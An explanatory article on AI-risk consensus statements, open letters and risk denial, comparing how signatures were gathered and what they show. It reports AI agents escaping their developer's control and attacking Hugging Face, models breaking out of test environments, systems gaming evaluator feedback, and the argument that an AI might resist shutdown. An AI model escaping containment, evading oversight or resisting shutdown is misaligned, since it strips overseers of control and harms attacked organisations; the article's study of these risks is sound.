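# Expert consensus statements on advanced AI risk and the effect of organised risk denial

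## What are expert consensus statements on AI risk, and what is risk denial?

Expert consensus statements on AI risk are texts in which researchers, often joined by company executives and public figures, warn that artificial intelligence could do severe harm. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit. Its single sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

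On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump, the US president, took the opposite view in six posts on his social network, Truth Social. In one post, reproduced in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX". In another, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), he said the fear of AI was wilder than "the Global Warming Scam".

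Many people who know the field well hold views between these extremes. Much of the dispute depends on words that both camps use loosely, especially "consensus" and "denial".

### The basic terms

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and the more capable ones that developers expect to follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a system general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images and audio.

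Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and specialists disagree widely about when anyone could. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* cited the AI Futures Project, a group led by a former OpenAI researcher, which gave an estimate of one to ten years. It also quoted Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks current systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans.

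Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Either could happen without the other. People might lose control of a system that then causes survivable harm, or they might destroy themselves with AI that obeyed every instruction. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, many AI researchers think the main danger is people, nations or groups using AI to attack their adversaries, for instance with a new pathogen.

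Researchers also mean different things by "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and concentrate on systems that actively undermine human control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that scientists wrote jointly, also includes cases where people passively hand over control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions across the literature and finds no common one. Two researchers who give different odds of "loss of control" may therefore not disagree, because they may have estimated the odds of different events.

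The case for expecting such harms starts with how developers train AI systems. They reward good outputs but cannot fully predict what a model will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. First, the reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developers wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators without making the answers more correct. Second, the model may learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, but when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but the worry is that a far more capable system with an unintended goal might resist being switched off, since it can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of very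 different goals to require the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. To cause harm, such a system would still need to be able to evade oversight and carry out long plans, and have enough access to do damage. Some sceptics doubt that AI will ever have these abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch the behaviour in time.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it. Five months later, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, a site where programmers store code. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts that the agents used message boards they had built for themselves to plan the attack. The episode makes it harder to argue that AI agents are incapable of long, coordinated action, but it is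 still far from a situation that nobody could reverse.

### Three meanings of "consensus"

Expert consensus can be measured as the share of experts who hold a view. In October 2026, the outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible.

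"Consensus" can also mean a text that no participant objects to, which is roughly how committees and diplomats use the word. Or it can mean agreement that is itself evidence of truth, as when a patient trusts a diagnosis because several doctors reached it separately. A group can have any one of these kinds of consensus without the others.

Suppose ten geologists study a quiet volcano. Eight think it will erupt this century and two think it will not. The two refuse to sign a forecast of an eruption, so the group settles on a sentence that all ten can accept, which says that the volcano deserves close monitoring. That sentence leaves out the prediction of an eruption, which 80 per cent of them share.

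How strongly the eight geologists who predict an eruption count as evidence depends on how they reached their view. If each geologist judges independently and is right 70 per cent of the time, each yes multiplies the odds of an eruption by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each no divides them by the same amount. The two noes cancel two of the yeses, so six remain, and even starting odds become (7/3)⁶, or about 161 to 1, for an eruption. But if all eight took their view from the same lecture, they count as one opinion against two independent ones. The odds are then (7/3) × (3/7)², or 3 to 7, so an eruption is less likely than not even though 80 per cent of the geologists still predict one.

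Nobody has a good measure of how independent opinions on AI risk are. Many of the people who warn about it have probably read the same few books and worked at the same few companies, and their critics may well have common sources of their own.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. He argues that policymakers can rely on it only if scientists can take part easily and without coercion. Writing before the United Nations formed its scientific panel on AI, he knew of no established process that did this for AI policy, and he wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to create one. The Singapore Consensus records agreement on what to study, but also "a lack of expert consensus" on how likely loss of control is.

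### Letters, negotiated statements and assessments

An open letter is a fixed text that people sign without negotiating its wording. It shows that its signatories were willing to endorse a claim publicly. The Center for AI Safety wanted such endorsements to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously, because it believed people found these concerns hard to voice.

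The signatures on a letter don't show how many people read it and declined to sign, or never saw it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions one notable absence, Meta's leaders. A short statement also attracts more signatures because it commits people to little. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can sign the one-sentence 2023 statement as comfortably as someone who puts it at 90 per cent.

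Signature counts can also include people who are not experts. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has more than 70,000 signatures, including Prince Harry's. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely. It does not specify which scientists would have to agree or how to measure their agreement.

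A negotiated statement is a text whose wording the participants worked out together before endorsing it. The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced one at its 2025 meeting in Shanghai. Its signatories, whom *The Loss of Control Playbook* describes as experts from universities, AI companies and independent organisations, wrote that AI systems outside anyone's control would pose "catastrophic and existential risks". Signing a negotiated statement is stronger evidence of a person's views than signing an open letter, because each participant had a chance to press for different wording. However, the organisers choose whom to invite, and therefore whose objections the drafters must address, and vague wording may hide a point on which the participants could not agree.

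A scientific assessment is a mandated review of the evidence by appointed experts, who may record their disagreements. The main example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which world leaders mandated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Readers can learn from the report what studies exist, how strong they are and where experts disagree. They cannot treat it as a vote, because its disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The report says that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider it likely enough to deserve attention, but it does not say how many hold each view. Bommasani, who helped write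 the 2026 edition, thinks the report should only synthesise evidence and that a separate process should form consensus.

### Who is an expert on a harm that has not happened?

Nobody has a record of being right about whether AI will wipe out humanity, because it has never happened. People who assess whether bridges are sound, by contrast, have seen many bridges stand and a few fall.

AI engineers know best what the systems can do and how fast that is changing. But training models doesn't teach them how a pathogen spreads or how a government behaves in a crisis, and many also have a financial stake in the answer. Safety researchers have examined the argument for loss of control in the most detail, but presumably many entered the field because they already found it convincing. Forecasters have measured track records, though only on questions that resolve within months or years. Forecasts about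 extinction can't be scored the same way, because humanity's survival can never be finally confirmed and nobody would be left to record its extinction. Social scientists study how institutions adopt, misuse and restrain technologies, which matters a great deal to whether a dangerous ability leads to a disaster. They may know much less about what the next model will be able to do.

Specialists who study one particular route to disaster can reach yet another conclusion. Gulf News cites researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, who concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. They added that this could change if militaries built AI into their decision-making.

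Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, called p(doom) in the field's slang, range from 0 to almost 100 per cent, so an average depends heavily on whose estimates it includes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0 per cent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 50 for Hinton and for the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and almost 100 for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both written for years on the dangers of AI. The five average about 60 per cent, but the average is 25 for LeCun and Hinton, the two Turing Award winners, and close to 100 for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. I would not put weight on any of these averages, because the figures come from a web page of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and nobody drew the five as a sample. Hinton's figure also differs between sources, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race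 Grow* puts it at 10 to 20 per cent.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that helps explain the spread. In the survey, 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such concepts. The paper infers that efforts to communicate AI safety should begin by teaching the concepts. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if worried people were more likely to read the safety literature, and we cannot tell from a single survey which explanation is correct.

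Some critics object to starting from the industry. The linguist Emily Bender has complained about "how expertise is being constructed" in news coverage of AI, and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* takes up her point, arguing that journalists believe industry insiders too readily and leave critics to the "sceptics box". The complaint is partly fair, and it applies to the industry's optimists as much as to those who predict doom. Employees of AI companies see unreleased models that outsiders do not, which is a reason to listen to them on what the models can do but gives them no special authority on whether humanity would survive.

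### Dissent and denial

Dissent means rejecting a claim while giving reasons and answering contrary evidence. Denial means rejecting a claim by methods that do not respond to evidence, such as alleging conspiracy or citing selectively. Denial is organised when a group with a common aim funds, coordinates or promotes it. These definitions concern how people argue, whatever they conclude, so a dissenter can put extinction risk at zero. People who put it at 90 per cent can also dismiss contrary evidence the way deniers do.

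People dispute the labels, and some writers apply them broadly. In a 2023 Time essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described the most influential responses to the risk as "denial, mockery, and resignation". The responses he criticised included the view that superintelligence is a long way off, which researchers can hold for good reasons.

Trump's defenders say his denial was narrow. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that by "hoax" the president meant the prediction that everyone will be dead in ten years, as Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports. Many researchers who worry about AI would also doubt that prediction. But Trump also called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", according to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*. That accuses the people who give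 the warnings of bad motives, which has no bearing on how likely the harm is.

Dissent can be hard to tell from denial even when both sides give arguments, as a dispute in October 2026 shows. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander replied to these arguments and also called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable", especially his social media posts. Pinker's arguments count as dissent under the definition above, whether or not the posts do.

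## What have the open letters said, and how were their signatures gathered?

The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published the earliest of these letters in January 2015. It urged researchers to make AI systems safe and beneficial as well as more capable. In 2017 the institute's conference at Asilomar, California, produced the Asilomar principles, a list of guidelines for AI research and its long-term consequences. The online explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that leaders of AI labs agreed to them. Neither text required any company to change its plans. Since 2023 some letters have asked for measures that would cost companies a great deal, and different people have signed them.

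### The pause letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest model. The drafters described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand or reliably control. They wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system's effects would be good and its risks manageable before building it. The demand applied to a handful of companies and did not cover most AI research.

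In the weeks before publication, the institute wrote personally to researchers and people in the industry, and hundreds of them signed. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the list grew to more than 50,000 names in under two months after publication. The early signatories gave the letter its credibility but had no say in its wording.

Struckman and Kupiec, who wrote their paper for an MIT course, wanted to know why those people had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions, some through written questionnaires, and spoke to 21 signatories in person. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved the account of their views. The paper did not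 go through peer review.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any of them expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Many did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warn about, and worried more about misinformation, people's attachment to chatbots, job losses or the concentration of power.

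They did agree that AI development was moving too fast. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said the speed bothered him because software developers usually release a product, see what goes wrong and revise it, but with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right". Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave cautious companies some cover. Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, and told the interviewers that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference".

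These interviews shouldn't be turned into percentages. About three quarters of the people emailed contributed nothing, signatories with reservations may have been keener than the rest to explain themselves, and MIT is overrepresented. But the interviews show that some people near the top of the list signed the letter without agreeing with its warning of existential catastrophe, or even with its central demand. The 50,000 signatures therefore don't show that 50,000 people expect AI to threaten humanity's survival.

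### The one-sentence statement of May 2023

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety took a different approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. The Los Angeles Times (2023) reported that the organisers meant it to "open up discussion". They kept it short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could still sign it.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the one-sentence statement. It also criticised the statement for not explaining what the risks were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. The criticism about severity is odd, since extinction is about as severe as a risk can be, but the rest is fair. The statement does not specify how AI could kill everyone, how likely that is or who in particular should act.

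This made it much easier for the industry to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the statement. None of them had signed the pause letter, which would have stopped their companies from training their next models. CIO Dive counted more than 300 signatories at launch, mostly academics and people working at technology companies.

The Center for AI Safety used stricter checks than a public petition would have, confirming each signatory by email or through personal contact. People who signed through the website had to confirm a work address, and the organisers published only names that met a certain standard, because they thought a more select list would carry more authority. The statement's page lists Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists", and Altman under "Other Notable Figures", along with Bill Gates and the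 US congressman Ted Lieu. Readers can therefore leave out the non-scientists when counting experts. But the two groups don't separate people who sell AI from people who don't, since Hassabis and Amodei are chief executives of AI companies.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. The Decoder noted that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, had not signed at the time of the launch either. Marcus had recently told the US Senate that he wanted more AI regulation, so his absence can't have meant he thought the technology needed no oversight. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face.

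### Red lines and a prohibition

In September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met, more than 200 people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories included ten Nobel Prize winners and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the call. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines", which would prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses, and to have them in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

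The call set a deadline for red lines but did not specify them. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) lists some of its examples, such as a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or carry out mass surveillance. The drafters left the choice to a later process in which governments would draft the lines, scientists would publish standards for checking them, and states would eventually negotiate a treaty. Yet many of the same people had already gone further in a separate statement the year before, which Transformer reports called for bans on AI that copies itself, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or deliberately underperforms in tests.

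More than 70 organisations also backed the call, but Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk did not. Jackson plausibly attributes this to the demand for binding rules, although the three may have had other reasons. Some of their senior colleagues did sign, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition that governments would lift only after "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and signed the statement, described it in the institute's announcement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. But the text does call for a prohibition, which would amount to more than a safety rule if nobody could ever meet its conditions. Signatories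 have therefore endorsed either a delay or a permanent ban, depending on whether they think scientists will soon know how to control superintelligence or never will.

The institute recruited signatories from well outside science. The first included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They also included five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. SiliconANGLE (2025) also lists half a dozen former members of the US Congress and three members of the European Parliament. This coalition is good evidence that concern about superintelligence crosses party lines, but not that experts agree.

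The list grew quickly. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported more than 700 names at launch, while The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported more than 1,000 and The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* more than 2,000, presumably because the outlets checked at different times. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety later put the count above 50,000. The most recent total is 71,390, including 5,000 that the Future of Life Institute attributes to a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

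### A coalition that does not claim expertise

The organisers of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 relied on organisations rather than scientists. Its website (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026) describes it as a declaration "for keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence" and displays the logos of about 40 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The Future of Life Institute, also one of them, presented the text as a set of shared principles for an "emerging pro-human movement".

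These groups have members whose lives AI will affect, and they can speak about what those members want. A teachers' union can object to the use of AI models in schools without understanding how developers train them. Because its authority doesn't come from technical expertise, its endorsement is no evidence about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The *Statement on Superintelligence* includes signatures from both technical experts and representatives of affected groups, and many readers will not notice which kind a particular signature is.

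### Pacing the Frontier

In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called on AI companies, in an open letter, to be more transparent about the risks. On 28 July 2026 a much larger group of AI company staff published another, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

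The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the speed of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

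*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), copies the list as it stood on launch day, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Early in August, the software developer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, as well as recruiters and sales staff. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

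Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who signed. Trask divided the number of signatures by staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google and DeepMind together. The Google figure is probably too high, because Trask's count of about 10,000 staff can cover only a small part of Google, while the signatories come from all over the company. The shares don't show what the people who didn't sign think. Mowshowitz noticed that hardly anyone had signed from xAI, Musk's AI company, and that well-known researchers had signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

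Many signatories wrote comments for the website or posted their reasons elsewhere, and they disagree sharply. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises a comment by Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause".

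### Two letters from scientists in autumn 2026

The next letter came from people who worked outside the AI industry. On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, and the number of signatories soon rose to almost 200. Times Higher Education describes them as mathematicians who wanted the society to declare the pace of AI development an emergency and to use its influence to convince the government and the media.

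An OpenAI model had reportedly solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the signatories judged that AI systems were now as good as the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject. They thought it "highly likely" that the systems were about as strong in cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and the development of biological agents. They concluded that nobody should dismiss the extinction warnings of former AI company employees as hype.

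The first part of this argument deserves a lot of weight, because Fellows of the Royal Society can judge whether a proof is good and have no obvious financial reason to flatter OpenAI. The later steps are much less secure. Ability at proofs, which mathematicians can check on paper, may not carry over to weapons, which have to work in the physical world. Even if it does, a dangerous ability would not necessarily lead to extinction. The signatories are well informed about these later steps, but they are not specialists in them.

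On 13 October 2026 another group of scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), after several companies had disclosed that their AI models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. The signatories make three recommendations:

- Organisations that build or test AI capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment immediately, and at first disconnect such models from the internet by default.
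- Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise good practice in alignment and containment and to keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents involving containment failures to that body, which would eventually make them public.

Press reports made the proposed body sound more powerful than it is. CNA's headline, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, suggests a general regulator. In the letter, the drafters propose a body that would set standards and collect reports. They do not propose that it license models or punish anyone, and they do not mention extinction.

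The site lists 420 signatories from universities and research institutes, with their titles, institutions and countries. Hinton and Bengio signed, but LeCun did not. According to CNA, LeCun has argued that the incidents mainly show engineering failures rather than an existential risk. The drafters had allowed for much of that view. They acknowledge that the incidents can be seen as lapses in standard security practice, and they ask for better security as well as more research on making models behave predictably.

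### Checking the names

| Letter | What the signatories asked for | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Hundreds before publication, then over 50,000 |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | Over 300 at launch |
| Red lines call, September 2025 | International agreement on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 | Over 200 people and 70 organisations |
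| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Over 700 in first reports, later 71,390 |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for tools to pace automated AI development | 1,134 on launch day, later 1,324 |
| Letter to the Royal Society, September 2026 | Declaration that AI's pace is an emergency | 42, later almost 200 |
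| Letter on AI and cybersecurity, October 2026 | Strict containment, a standards body and incident reports | 420 |

The two letters with the most signatures have very demanding texts, one calling for a pause and the other for a prohibition. Both came from the Future of Life Institute, which let the public sign. The size of a list therefore depends mainly on who was eligible to sign it. The prohibition letter has over 200 times as many signatures as the *Statement on AI Risk*, but this does not mean it has over 200 times as much support among experts.

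Anyone can look up a professor who signed the cybersecurity letter at the university it lists. *Pacing the Frontier* is harder to check, because 267 of its 1,134 launch-day entries, nearly a quarter, give an employer but no name. Readers have to trust the organisers that these people exist and work where the list says they do. The organisers had a good reason to allow anonymous entries, since employees may fear for their careers and the list would otherwise have left out the people with the most to lose. One OpenAI researcher appears under his online pseudonym, Roon, although he says he signed with his real name and the organisers thought the pseudonym was "cooler".

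Even perfect verification would only establish that a real person agreed to appear on the list. Vardi's signature on the pause letter was genuine.

### What vague wording gains and loses

If people sign a statement only when they accept every claim in it, each added claim can only reduce the number of signatures. Drafters who want many signatures will therefore cut claims or make them vaguer until little remains. *Pacing the Frontier* partly fits this description. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, credits its success to three choices. The drafters asked for preparation rather than immediate action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out the threat to human survival.

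Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for many years that superintelligence could kill everyone, thought the drafters had given up too much. He objected in particular to the phrase "address emerging risks". He argued that readers will think of models that break out of test environments, while a signatory may mean machines that improve themselves and wipe out humanity. In reply, thezvi agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible but defended it, because he thought no stronger wording would have attracted so many important names. The ambiguity probably helped to recruit signatories, but it also means that nobody can tell from the list how many of them fear extinction.

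But some people sign a letter without accepting every claim in it. Rosman told Struckman and Kupiec that "you weigh it up" and sign if you agree on average. Under that rule, a letter can gain signatures by making more claims. Suppose there are 300 people in three equal groups. One group worries about extinction, another about misinformation and another about jobs, and everyone doubts the other two groups' claims. Each person gives a letter 3 points for the claim they share, subtracts 1 for each claim they doubt, and signs if the total is above zero. A letter about extinction alone gets 100 signatures. A letter that makes all three claims scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 with everyone and gets 300, even though 200 of the signatories doubt that extinction is a serious risk.

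Judging by the interviews, the pause letter seems to have worked somewhat like this. The *Statement on AI Risk* could not, because it makes a single claim. Its signatories committed themselves to very little, but that claim was the only thing in the text they could have been signing for. One short sentence is therefore a better way to learn whether experts accept a particular claim than a long letter with ten times as many names.

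The clearest evidence that weaker demands attract industry insiders is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign a letter that would have halted their companies' training runs, but two months later signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of them. Staff at AI companies followed a similar pattern. SiliconANGLE found two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories of the proposed prohibition in October 2025, and nine months later more than 850 people at those two companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* recruited inside the companies and accepted anonymous signatures, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Some of those 850 people might have signed a stronger text if asked that week.

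Drafters can also keep a text specific by choosing a narrower subject. The scientists who signed the cybersecurity letter were able to agree on three fairly concrete measures because the measures make sense whether or not one believes that AI could end humanity. For the same reason, their 420 signatures are no evidence either way about extinction risk.

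## How are joint scientific texts and official assessments written?

Scientists who write a text together can change its wording, unlike people who sign an open letter. Usually a few of them write a draft and the rest comment on it, by email or in a meeting. When someone objects to a sentence, the group can cut it, soften it from "will" to "could", attribute it to "some experts", or keep it and record the objection. To judge how much agreement a sentence reflects, a reader needs to know who could object to it and who made the final decision when an objection remained.

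### Statements by Chinese and Western scientists

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior scientists from China and the West discuss extreme risks from AI and try to agree on a statement. Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first dialogue near Oxford in 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists three more, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Outsiders see only the final statements and signatures, so they can't tell which sentences the participants argued over or dropped. The signatories vary between meetings. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Yao as a signatory in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, but Hinton only in Beijing and Venice.

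The demands became more specific over the first three meetings. In Oxford the scientists called for global action. In Beijing they agreed on red lines, including a prohibition on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators. The Venice text, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers of the most advanced AI to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. A regulator would therefore not have to show that a model is dangerous before stopping it. The signatories suggested that countries could enforce global standards by allowing only compliant companies to sell in their markets.

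IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asks states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and support independent research on how to verify safety claims. Economists call something a public good if everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to pay for it. If one country prevents a disaster that would have crossed borders, the others are safer too. Each country therefore has some reason to leave the expense to its neighbours, which is the economic case for an international agreement.

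The scientists in Shanghai focused on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. None of the four statements is binding. The people who signed in Beijing agreed that governments and companies should respect certain limits, but they can't enforce them.

Agreement between scientists from rival countries still has some value, because a warning about AI that Chinese and American scientists sign together is harder to dismiss as a ploy to slow a competitor down. But the organisers chose the participants, so the statements cannot show how many other scientists in either country would sign.

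### Papers by large groups

In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 22 others published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It is unusual for so many people to agree on a specific spending figure, but AI has changed so much since then that the paper is now mostly of historical interest.

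The Singapore Consensus of 2025 covers what research scientists should do, which is easier to agree on. Its planning committee had eight academics, six of whom had co-written the Science paper (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five people who coordinated the writing worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, although all contributors gave their own views rather than their employers'. The agreed priorities include better ways to monitor AI systems and to make society more resilient when something goes wrong. A researcher who thinks loss of control is very unlikely can support both, so the group did not have to settle how likely it is.

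In September 2026 more than 20 people published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun did not take part. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures do not commit their companies.

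The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. If AI systems could do that work, a developer could run many copies at once, which would be like hiring millions more researchers. These copies would help build better AI systems, which could then do the research even faster. To show how far automation has gone, the paper cites Anthropic's own report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

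The paper's forecast is carefully worded. According to InfoCom, the paper names limits on computing hardware, the difficulty of automating all of the research, and diminishing returns to research as things that could slow or prevent an explosion. Its summary says "preliminary evidence suggests" that the feedback loop could overcome such frictions, and it attributes the view that full automation could come within a few years to "some experts". People with very different forecasts could sign this, as they could the one-sentence statement of 2023.

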